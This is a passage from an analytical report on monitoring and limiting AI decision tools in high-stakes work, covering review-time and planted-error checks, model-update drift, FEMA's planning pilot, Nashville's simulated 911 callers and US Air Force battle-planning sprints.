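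The patterns are not yet reliable enough to identify a careless user. None appeared in all three tasks, and the hesitation pattern comes from only nine people. The participants were recruited through two universities, had an average age of 22, and had little to lose from a bad itinerary. Liu and colleagues say that they have too little data for a predictive model and that time pressure could produce the same behaviour. For example, a planner who pastes in an excellent plan five minutes before a deadline would look much like one who hasn't read it.

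They suggest using the patterns to trigger help during the task. For example, when someone pastes in a large block of text, the software could highlight the names and numbers to check. This seems better than using the patterns to score employees, who would soon learn to retype text instead of pasting it.

### Whether reviewers have time to review

Overreliance may be a staffing problem. If the tool produces plans faster than people can check them, even conscientious reviewers will start to skim. The organisation should therefore track how many cases each reviewer handles, how long each check takes and how large the backlog is.

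Monitoring should measure whether the tool has reduced the work, rather than assume it has or rely on staff to say so. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their burden had fallen. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing work.

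Review time is most useful when the organisation knows how long a proper check takes. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, or about 13 notes an hour. Thirty approvals an hour for similar notes would be a strong sign that nobody was reading them properly. A long review time is less informative, since the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else.

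A record of what the reviewer looked at is better. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times that it looked up a line exposing the mistake, and failed only when it hadn't looked one up. People may be worse than the AI at recognising an error in front of them, as the mammography experiment suggests, but a reviewer who never opened the flood map can't have checked the route against it.

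### Drift after a model update

A tool can change overnight when its supplier replaces the underlying model. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with suppliers' releases and to check new features before staff started using them.

Before switching to a new version, the organisation can run it and the old one on the same stored cases and inspect every case where the answer changed. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes such a check for updates to the rules that decide which actions an AI agent may take. Comparing only average scores can hide new errors. Suppose both versions of a planning tool get 180 of 200 cases right, but the new one fixes ten old errors and makes ten new ones. The score stays at 90%, even if all ten new errors involve hospital evacuations. Each case also needs several runs, as the Singapore chatbot's inconsistent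 answers showed.

Experts also have to audit new plans, which requires one of the thresholds that the NIST participants found missing. For example, if experts used to find serious flaws in 10% of plans and now review 50 random plans each month, they would expect to find about five flawed ones. The organisation might decide to investigate if they find ten or more.

If the true rate of flawed plans has not changed, this alarm will go off in about 2.5% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the rate has doubled to 20%, the alarm has only a 56% chance of going off in the first month. That is acceptable if the alarm leads to a larger sample and not an immediate shutdown. Checking another 200 plans, with a limit of 30 flawed ones, would detect a doubling about 97% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

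An update can also make users less safe even when the tool has improved overall. Planners may have learned that the old version was bad at estimating travel times and checked those estimates closely. If the new version is good at travel times but worse at shelter capacity, they will be checking the wrong estimates. The organisation should therefore repeat the planted-error drill after a major update.

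### Incident reports

A month without incident reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that problems went unreported. Workshop participants said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, that it is unclear where to send different kinds of report, and that public tracking depends heavily on news coverage. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 entries in the public AI Incident Database and found that overreliance made up a sustained share of them over the past decade. The database doesn't record how often people used AI without incident, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

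Error reports within an organisation are more useful if they state when somebody found the error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the severity of each defect in AI-generated research work and whether they found it during review, after review but before use, or in use. The same record would work for plans. Suppose that staff find 40 errors in one quarter, ten of them after review, and 60 in the next, six of them after review. The total has risen, but the share of known errors that got past review has fallen from 25% to 10%. A rise in reports can therefore be a good sign, if the organisation is looking as hard as before for errors after review. The true share is higher in both quarters, because the errors that nobody noticed also got past review.

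People will report more if reporting doesn't hurt them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a tool not harm anyone's career, even where managers measure staff on speed. The same protection should cover anyone who admits to approving a bad plan.

### Loss of unaided skill

Planners who let a tool do most of the work may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for overreliance. Testing for lost skill requires measuring how people perform after the tool is taken away. The mammography experiment doesn't show lost skill, because the radiologists had the wrong advice while they were reading and might have read as well as before without it.

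Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments on writing that come closer to showing a lasting loss of skill. People who had written with a language model produced less varied ideas and phrasing, even after the researchers removed the model. However, less varied writing is not necessarily less skilled. Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that losing mental arithmetic to calculators matters little because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow, whereas a language model is less reliable and may weaken the judgment people need to catch its errors.

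An organisation can measure whether staff can still plan well on their own by giving them planning exercises to do without the tool, before release and then at regular intervals. Experts can score the plans without knowing when staff wrote them. A comparison group without the tool would help, since scores could also fall after a long spell without emergencies. If scores fall, the simplest remedy is regular work without the tool.

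### Linking signals to actions

Monitoring is pointless if nobody acts on the findings, but sending every finding to a busy manager is impractical. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) sorts findings into four levels adapted from a US military safety standard. Catastrophic failures halt automated processing, and critical ones require human review before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures are sampled periodically, and software handles negligible ones.

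A test of the scheme covered 220 runs of an AI system that checked invented audit documents. The scheme sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 for automated tracking. But the researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, and the monitors could not distinguish these from clean ones. The researchers blame faults in how the system's parts fitted together, which they say hid everything else. Whatever the reason, the test shows that the scheme can reduce the number of findings people have to read, but not that it's safe to leave the rest unread.

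The rules for a planning tool might look like this. The numbers are examples, and each organisation would have to set its own before release.

| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance or override rate | A sudden change with no known cause | Investigate with a planted-error drill |
| Flawed plans in the monthly sample | 10 or more of 50, against a baseline of 5 | Investigate with 200 more plans |
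| The larger sample | 30 or more flawed plans of 200 | Return to the supervised pilot |
| Planted errors | Staff accept more than 10% of one dangerous kind | Narrow the use: planners do that part themselves |
| Reviewer workload | Less time per plan than a proper check takes | Narrow the use: cap the number of plans |
| Model update | A dangerous new error in the stored cases | Keep the old version, and return the new one to offline tests |
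| Unaided drills | Scores below the level before release | Narrow the use: schedule work without the tool |
| Incident reports | Death, serious injury or a near miss to which the tool's advice may have contributed | Stop using the tool for that task until the cause is known |

The acceptance rate should prompt only an investigation because it can't show whether anything is wrong. The same applies to any score the tool gives its users, such as Penda's "left in red" rate. A planted-error drill measures overreliance directly, so it can justify a restriction. Having planners do the dangerous part themselves also has some experimental support. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's answers improved where the model was right but not meaningfully where it was wrong. People who worked on separate parts of the problem without seeing its answers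 did not show this imbalance.

One severe failure must be enough to suspend a tool, even though a single case is almost no evidence of its error rate. If a tool sends an ambulance convoy towards a flooded tunnel, the agency should stop using it for routing that day, because a second convoy could be lost while the agency waits for a statistically significant result. If the cause turns out to be a typing mistake in the road data, the agency can resume using the tool within hours.

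Stopping the tool also causes disruption, which gets worse as people come to depend on it. An agency whose planners can no longer draw up an evacuation by hand will be tempted to keep a faulty tool running through a hurricane, even if its rules require stopping. The stop rule should therefore name the method that replaces the tool, and staff should rehearse that method often enough that they can realistically switch the tool off.

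## Disaster planning and emergency-call training

The evacuation planner in the examples above is imaginary, but emergency agencies do use language models, so far mostly outside live emergencies. Planners use them to draft documents months before a storm, and one city uses them to simulate callers when training its emergency call-takers. Live response differs largely because there is less time to correct mistakes. A county has months to find a mistake in a draft plan, and a trainer can correct a bad practice call the same day, but a call-taker who has sent an ambulance to the wrong street may have only a few minutes to redirect it.

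### FEMA's planning assistant

A hazard mitigation plan describes the natural hazards a community faces and the projects that would reduce the damage, such as larger storm drains. Local governments need an approved plan to qualify for certain grants from FEMA, the US disaster agency. Those grant programmes allocated over $3 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, so a small town that can't finish its plan loses access to a major source of funding.

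In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, announced three pilots of generative AI. One would help local governments identify risks and develop strategies for these plans, according to *Department of Homeland Security unveils new Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo). FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*, undated slides marked as a draft, describes how the pilot would work. FEMA picked communities in its Region II (New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) and Region VI (Texas and four neighbouring states) because they differed from one another and were at different stages of planning. Participants took online training on wording requests and on the tool's limits, then used PARC and other approved tools, which drew on public FEMA documents and existing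 plans.

FEMA promised regular audits, data checks and human review of the output. The slides don't specify who would review it or how many errors would be acceptable.

Drafting disaster plans is a good task to start with. Planners have time to check a draft, residents can comment on it, and FEMA has to approve it, which lowers the chance of a missed error in the expected-loss test. But approval mainly shows that a plan meets federal requirements. A draft based on other communities' plans could read well, meet every requirement and still leave out a creek that floods each spring, so someone who knows the town has to check for omissions.

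DHS expected to report results by the end of 2024, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*, and that October it announced that all three pilots had been successful. According to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*, FEMA's pilot still appeared to be in a preliminary phase. The pilot's main finding was that improving users' understanding of AI and hearing from communities was "an important first step". In January 2025 DHS (2025) released a playbook for state and local governments that includes a case study of the pilot. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) lists the playbook's seven lessons, which are reasonable but not specific to high-stakes planning. They include winning leaders' support, checking existing technology before deployment and measuring results continuously.

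No known evaluation covers the plans that communities drafted with PARC, and no known account describes what FEMA did with the tool afterwards. It is unclear, then, what test PARC passed.

A useful evaluation would have taken fairly little extra work, because FEMA reviews the plans anyway. It could have compared the corrections FEMA's reviewers requested, and the hours local staff spent, for plans written with and without the tool. To catch omissions, a local engineer could have listed the town's main hazards before seeing the draft.

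### Simulated callers in Nashville

The Nashville project has published much more about its results. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a training system that Vanderbilt University researchers built with the Metro Nashville Department of Emergency Communications. Training one new call-taker can take up to 720 hours of one-on-one instruction. This takes experienced staff off the phones when many American centres already lack more than a quarter of their staff.

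A trainer chooses one of 57 incident types, such as a cardiac arrest or a building fire, and adds circumstances such as severe weather. The trainer also picks one of 100 caller profiles, which differ in age, emotional state, command of English and vulnerability. A language model then plays the caller over ordinary telephone equipment. After the call, software checks the conversation against the agency's rules and writes a report on what the trainee did and missed. Quality assurance staff compare the report with the recording before the result goes to the trainers.

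The team delivered a basic version within a month and first ran it on 18 workstations in a controlled setting, with training coordinators and early adopters. It then added users group by group. After six months the system had 190 users and 1,120 completed sessions. A chart in the paper shows the same number of sessions for 114 trainees, so the 190 probably includes trainers and other staff.

Chen and Ma write that each expansion followed demonstrated reliability, but they give neither the size of the steps nor the results required for each one, so another agency could copy the sequence but not the criteria for moving to the next step. The team also kept changing the system during the rollout. That makes sense for a training tool, where fixing a fault quickly matters more than measuring it accurately, but the 1,120 sessions therefore don't all test the same version. They also average only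 about 20 per incident type. Even if the simulated caller had behaved properly in all 20 sessions of one type, its true fault rate for that type could be as high as 14%.

Staff had asked for "more realistic training scenarios" but couldn't define realism, and the researchers assumed it meant more kinds of incident. The first lesson from the rollout came when coordinators tried the prototype and both sides saw that the variety of callers mattered more. Handling a heart attack call from a calm native speaker takes different skills from handling the same call from someone panicking in a second language. Coordinators began bringing in clips of real calls and asking for scenarios with similar distress or background noise.

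This complicates the advice to set every gate in advance, since nobody in Nashville could have written the right one at the start. An early stage where mistakes do little harm is a good time to find out what to measure, so that the organisation can set the gate before the stakes rise.

Marking the trainees was harder than playing the caller. When the team gave a language model, Llama 3.2, a transcript and the rules, its success rate fell from 78% to 42% as the text grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and newer models can handle far longer texts, but a single overall verdict from any model is hard to check. The team therefore translated 1,651 of the agency's requirements into formal logic. The model now answers only narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address, and ordinary software checks whether that happened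 within the first three turns.

On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method that used a language model alone. Chen and Ma say that the design provides "verifiable correctness guarantees", which is true of the logic but not of the model's answers to the narrow questions. The paper doesn't say whether the percentages refer to whole calls or single requirements. If they refer to single requirements, and errors are independent, the method would produce an entirely correct report only about 39% to 51% of the time for a protocol with the average of about 16 required actions (0.943¹⁶ ≈ 0.39 and 0.959¹⁶ ≈ 0.51), which is a strong reason to keep the quality assurance staff.

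Those staff also deal with complaints about the system. One trainee reported an error because the software gave no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling or the cross-streets. Reviewers found that the trainee had made the mistake in 28% of error reports. If developers had acted on every complaint, they would have loosened rules that were working. Reviewers did not blame the trainee in the other 72%, so user reports were still worth reading. However, reviewers saw the software's reasoning along with the recording and may have accepted that reasoning too readily.

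Harder calls produced lower scores and more disputes. The early reports listed everything the trainee had missed, and many trainees abandoned difficult sessions. After the team also included what the trainee had done well, completion of the most complex scenarios rose from 76% to 89%. There was no control group, so practice may explain part of the increase. Completing a session is also weak evidence that the trainee learned from it.

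### From practice calls to real ones

Training is a useful early stage for a conversational tool because it tests whole conversations, which a silent trial does not. In a practice call, a staff member responds to every turn, and no caller is in danger if the model says something absurd. Trainers can also stage the kinds of call that come in only once a decade.

If a feedback report wrongly praises a shortcut, a trainee could learn to skip asking for cross-streets and might then do so on every call for years. Someone has to catch such errors before the trainee starts answering real calls.

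Success at this stage is weak evidence of how a model would perform on live calls, mainly because the roles are reversed. In Nashville the model plays the person in trouble and a human answers. An assistant on live calls would have to get an address from someone who is screaming, on a bad line, with a television on. A model can convincingly imitate a frightened caller and still be unable to understand one. Practising the answering role against simulated callers would help only up to a point, because a model may understand another model's speech more easily than a real person's.

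The study does not show that the trainees became better call-takers. Chen and Ma leave performance on live calls, progress to certification and staff retention for future research. They kept the training system separate from operations, with no access to live emergency calls.

An agency that wanted AI help on live calls would have to start again with offline tests of that task. The rule-checking software would be a sensible intermediate step. Supervisors manually review fewer than 10% of calls, so the software could screen recordings of the rest and flag some for a supervisor to hear. Because those calls are over, an error can't hurt the caller. After that, an assistant that suggests addresses could go through a silent trial.

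It is at least possible to gather enough evidence for such a tool. American emergency-call centres handle over 240 million calls a year, and the correct address eventually becomes known for many of them.

### What emergency managers want and what they can buy

Emergency managers would most like AI to help during a disaster. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, who named 40 promising uses. They favoured situational awareness, meaning a current picture of what is happening and where, and mentioned planning about half as often. The study is part of the AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) Initiative, which the Markle Foundation, an American charity, set up to promote responsible use of AI in emergency management.

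Many participants already use chatbots for research, notes, translation and even incident action plans, which set out what responders will do in the next few hours or days. Some use personal accounts and enter only public information because they don't know how the chatbot company stores data. Managers worried that their less experienced staff would miss errors in the output. Because the participants were willing to attend workshops about AI, the report is a better guide to what enthusiasts and worriers think than to how common either group is.

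Human review, the usual answer to these worries, is less reliable in agencies with few staff. The report found that more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. One participant, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses language models at night to research plans he works on during the day. In an office like his, the person who reviews the tool's output is probably the person who asked for it. An incident plan written in the middle of the night has no equivalent of the second reader that FEMA's approval provides for a mitigation plan.

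*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND for the same initiative, divided the field into 45 task areas and found 1,179 AI products that might support them, with at least nine in every area. About 53% of the products were for response, 36% for recovery and only 12% for preparedness. An agency that wanted to start with preparedness, where mistakes are easiest to correct, would therefore have about 140 products to choose from, compared with more than 600 for response, where mistakes are hardest to correct.

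Most of the products need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster may cut. About 68% of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical help. RAND catalogued the products from public information and did not observe how they performed, so a count of nine products for a task shows only that several companies are trying to sell them. Jensen and colleagues list as an open research question whether large language models can effectively support emergency management tasks.

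Part of the difficulty is getting a model the data it needs. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report for DHS, used two invented disasters, an earthquake and a drone-swarm attack, to identify the data that AI systems would need. It considered each from the viewpoint of a well-staffed city and of a small rural office. Much of the information in emergency management exists only on paper, on sticky notes or in conversations, where a language model can't reach it. This is a bigger problem for response tools, which need radio reports from the last few minutes, than for planning tools, which can use documents from the year before.

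Barr and colleagues also say that hallucinations, in which a model produces inaccurate or made-up information, are a barrier to using language models where the consequences are serious. Better data can reduce hallucinations, but records of past disasters have gaps that skew what a model learns. Their report surveys technology and does not test whether any particular tool overcomes these problems.

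RAND's question probably has 45 answers, and agencies could look for some of them in the exercises they already run. Exercises give planners practice, just as practice calls do for call-takers. Organisers can plant a false report of a collapsed bridge and see whether the tool repeats it and whether anyone notices.

Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) outlines seven stages of adoption: prepare, scan, plan, commit, exercise, expand and integrate. In the "exercise" stage, an agency launches the tool in a controlled setting tied to its normal work and trains staff on it. The AIDE initiative also plans pilots with a small group of agencies and research into when human review is essential. But the stages mostly describe how ready the agency is. The outline sets no error rate that would block expansion and has no stage for withdrawing a tool, so the agency would have to define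 both.

### Sorting the tasks

Some non-conversational tools also need limits. Government Technology describes a pilot in which software scored disaster damage on FEMA's scale from one to five, while about 60 people assessed the same damage on the ground for comparison. The software processed the data in about 23 minutes and was 96% accurate "within one number". That standard is lenient, since random guesses would fall within one number of random scores 52% of the time. The result supports using the software to decide where inspectors go first, but not to settle a family's claim, because one number could be the difference between a damaged house and an uninhabitable one.

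The table sorts this and other tasks. Judgments marked "inference" in the last column follow from the stakes and the evidence above and do not appear in any of the named works.

| Task | Decision | Reason | Source of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a hazard mitigation plan | Use, with local review | Planners have months to correct it | FEMA chose the task and required human checks; the rest is inference |
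| Practice calls with a simulated caller | Use, with staff checking the reports | No real caller depends on the model | Chen and Ma |
| Screening recordings of real calls | Restrict: a supervisor listens before it affects anyone's job | The marks are sometimes wrong | Inference |
| Scoring damage | Restrict: only to decide where inspectors go first | An error of one number could change a family's aid | Inference |
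| Summarising reports during a disaster | Restrict: staff check the original report before acting | An invented or missing report could misdirect crews within minutes | Greenberg and Anderson call for human validation before action; checking the original is inference |
| Drafting and translating public warnings | Restrict: an official approves each one, and a fluent speaker checks translations | A warning reaches thousands of people at once | Greenberg and Anderson describe human-approved notifications; the translation check is inference |
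| Putting the training system on live calls | Exclude | Its results come from a different task | Chen and Ma kept it off live calls in Nashville; the general rule is inference |
| Ordering or cancelling an evacuation without an official | Exclude | Many lives depend on it, and evacuations are too rare to test it on | Greenberg and Anderson want officials to remain accountable for decisions; the exclusion is inference |

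The two exclusions differ in how long they should last. The first applies to one system, however well its trainees do, but a different tool could still qualify for use alongside live call-takers. The second is harder to lift because a county may order only a few evacuations in a decade. Even after ten correct decisions in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 26%, based on the 3/*n* rule corrected for the small sample.

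These limits have to depend on the task, because the same software may be used for all of them. One expert in the AIDE workshops suggested giving an AI tool the existing plan and the latest situation report, then asking it for the day's critical tasks. That request takes seconds to type, and it turns a drafting aid into an adviser on live response. Federal requirements for high-impact uses of AI apply to federal agencies, so a county has to write its own rule for this use. The rule could require a second person to check the tool's advice once the emergency operations centre opens. An office with one employee would need to arrange in advance for a neighbouring county or the state to supply that person.

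## US Air Force experiments with AI battle plans

The US Air Force has run exercises that emergency agencies could adapt to test their own tools. In 2025 it gave battle staff and AI software the same simulated military problems and compared their "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans from which a commander chooses. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the human plans.

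### How a sprint works

The Air Force calls the experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each lasts two weeks and is held at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, because certifying new software for classified networks can take months. Most of the participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. The battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to give the Air Force a baseline. Software teams watch them, write tools to help, and test the tools in similar scenarios while the battle managers comment.

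The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the 2025 sprints covered one of these decisions. DASH 1, in April, was about whether an object should become a target. DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best weapon for a known target, and DASH 3, in September, was about building a full course of action around that choice, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Six companies and one military team built tools for DASH 2, and the same number took part in DASH 3.

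As far as the Air Force has disclosed, none of the tools was conversational. They took in data from the simulation and, in DASH 2, returned a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Some did contain language models, and one company, Raft, said in an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions that its system combined them with AI agents. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* contrasts the software in DASH 1 with chatbots, which wait for a user's prompt. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about conversational tools. An officer who can ask follow-up questions might catch more errors, or might be talked out of a justified doubt, as some participants were in the survival-ranking experiment.

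The DASH 2 results below come mainly from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and the DASH 3 results from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article. The time humans took in DASH 2 comes from remarks to reporters by Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that leads the experiments, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

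| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by software | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of software's answers | On a par with people | 97% viable for the best tool |
| Quality of people's answers | No figure published | 48% viable |

### More plans to check

The Department of War also reported that the DASH 2 tools generated 30 times more options than human teams. The tools are clearly much faster than people, but the size of the advantage depends on what the Air Force counted. Claude said that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, which is about three times as many options and 120 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team,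 said the tools were 16 times as fast.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If software has the same error rate as people but produces 30 times as many solutions, it produces 30 times as many invalid ones. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 solutions for a problem would be invalid, and if 90% were valid, 30 would be. The tools rank the solutions because nobody could check them all under time pressure. The Air Force has not published the most useful measure, which would be the share of valid solutions among the first few on the list.

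The plans that software ranks highest could be worse than average. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when the sensor may not work. Software that ignores clouds will rank the weapon as highly as it would on a clear day, and may rank it first if it is close to the target and quick to launch.

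Ohlund said that a single fix to one company's software would have raised validity from 70% to over 90%, but this rise did not happen during the experiment. Like the Singapore hospital chatbot after its correction, the repaired tool would need testing on new problems.

### Testing the 97% against the 48%

In DASH 3, the Air Force compared the best of several tools with human performance overall. It has not published the other tools' scores, the number of plans it judged or its criteria for "viable and tactically valid". It also has not disclosed whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

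Choosing the tool with the best score favours tools that were lucky. Suppose all seven teams' tools really produced viable plans 85% of the time, and evaluators judged 30 independent plans from each. Any one tool would have about a 5% chance of producing at least 29 viable plans, a score of about 97% or higher. There would be about a 29% chance that at least one of the seven did so. Judging thousands of plans would reduce the role of luck, but only if the plans covered many different problems, because plans for the same problem tend to share the same faults.

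Even if the tool's true rate were 85%, it would be far above 48%, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The test conditions may explain more of it. Ohlund described them in a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People trained mainly in air operations had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of real weapons data.

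People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company whose tool scored 97% had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's score therefore reflects the engineers' preparation as well as the software. In a war the data would change every day, and someone would have to keep preparing it.

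The Air Force chose these conditions deliberately, and there is a case for them. Junior staff also face unfamiliar problems with too little time in real crises, and the problems were new to the software too. But a well-staffed headquarters would have a naval officer to ask about the drifting ship. A fairer test would give people the tidied data and include a crew with the right specialists. It would also compare the best tool with the best crew, or the typical tool with the typical crew.

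The Air Force says it wants a person to choose among the software's plans, but neither percentage measures performance under that arrangement. Measuring it requires comparing crews that have the tool with crews that don't. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared human-only with human-machine performance, but the published accuracy result is for the software. In DASH 1, the staff worked unaided first and then used AI in a similar scenario, so practice may account for part of the reported sevenfold increase in speed.

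A crew that writes viable plans only 48% of the time may also struggle to recognise a bad one. Judging a plan is usually easier than writing it, but software probably outperforms people most on the problems they are least able to check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours starting with narrow tasks for this reason. He explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators then still have a fairly good idea of what the right answer should look like, whereas DASH 3 tested nearly the opposite case.

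### No hallucinations, but subtle errors

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. Henley's article defines hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", but by that definition there must have been some, since 3% of even the best tool's plans were judged not viable. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as invented aircraft or weapons.

On that reading, his statement is compatible with Claude's account of DASH 2, in which some of the software's plans would not have worked. Choosing an infrared weapon for a cloudy day is a more dangerous error than inventing an aircraft, because the weapon is real and the plan looks plausible, while an experienced officer would probably notice an invented aircraft.

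The 97% does not show that developers have solved this problem. The DASH simulations could not fully represent weather, so in DASH 3 the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Avoiding a closed airfield is much easier than working out that clouds will block a particular sensor.

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some inaccurate decisions arose because the Air Force had not provided weather variables. A person would have considered the weather without a reminder. Adding a weather feed would help with that fault, but the data might also omit other factors, such as a damaged runway or a refugee camp near the target.

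### What a good score can justify

Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, described the sprints as experiments rather than tests that people expect to pass. He said the results go to others, who make sure a tool is ready for operations. After DASH 3, Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

An Air Force sprint is an offline test, though one with real users. A poor score is a good reason to hold a tool back, because war is harder than the simulation. If a tool scores well, that justifies a silent trial with real data on a classified network, but it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a real war, such as the 2026 Iran campaign.

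The Air Force is now considering a shorter route to classified networks. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, about a sprint held in July 2026, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth as saying that the Air Force could move a tool to those networks "once a capability is validated here". The article gives no passing score for validation. That may not matter much if the move leads only to a silent trial, but if it leads to use by planning staff, the process lacks a defined standard that the tool must meet first.

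A sprint on a single decision cannot show how errors build up. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in battle management. If each step were right 97% of the time, and errors were independent and uncorrected, about 67% of plans would have no mistakes (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the steps in a larger experiment called MASH, using tools from different teams. One battle manager said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions, but he gave no error rate.

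The 2025 results also do not show how the tools would cope with an enemy who adapts. The July 2026 sprint came closer, with game theory and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario, but the Air Force published no viability scores for it. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the service does not really know how to represent the confusion and uncertainty of combat. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also reports that Niewood plans to use the same AI tools for the enemy side. This could produce a faster and more varied opponent, but one that overlooks the same things as the planning tool. If neither side's software considers clouds, for example, the exercise will not expose the mistake. Some of the opponents should be experienced people who have studied the tool and are trying to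 beat it.

The effects of bad data are easier to test. The DASH 3 briefing came from the organisers, whereas reports in a war may be late, contradictory or planted by the enemy. Testers could move an air-defence battery without updating the tool's map, or insert a false report, then count how many plans depend on the error. They should also check whether the tool warns its users when two reports conflict.

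The sprints put people under stress for an hour, which does not reproduce the fatigue of a night shift in the third week of a campaign. Fatigue matters most when the person's main job is to approve plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point, and said that this increased her trust. Using a plan as a starting point is sensible, but an exhausted officer with a commander waiting might approve it unchanged. Exercises could measure this risk by planting flawed plans early and late in long shifts, with and without a senior officer pressing for an answer, and comparing how many the staff reject.

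A next stage would therefore need a frozen version of the tool, new problems, and crews assigned at random to work with or without it. Outside experts who don't know which crews had the tool would score each crew's final plan, the time taken including checks, and the share of planted errors the crew caught. The gate would need a separate limit on the worst errors, such as a strike that would hit civilians or friendly forces. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate of these errors is below 1% would take about 300 independent problems without such an error, and DASH 2 had only about 20 problems.

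## AI planning tools in the 2026 Iran campaign

The Air Force tested its planning tools on invented problems, but US forces used one in a real war. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, they used an AI system, the Maven Smart System, to help find targets and plan strikes. Maven had been used in exercises for years, but its language model was added later, and seven weeks before the war the Pentagon had ordered faster release of such models. Much of the evidence needed to judge the result is still secret, including how many people checked the targets.

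### What Maven does

The fullest public account of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Project Maven began in 2017 to build software that would search drone video and point analysts to anything of interest, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

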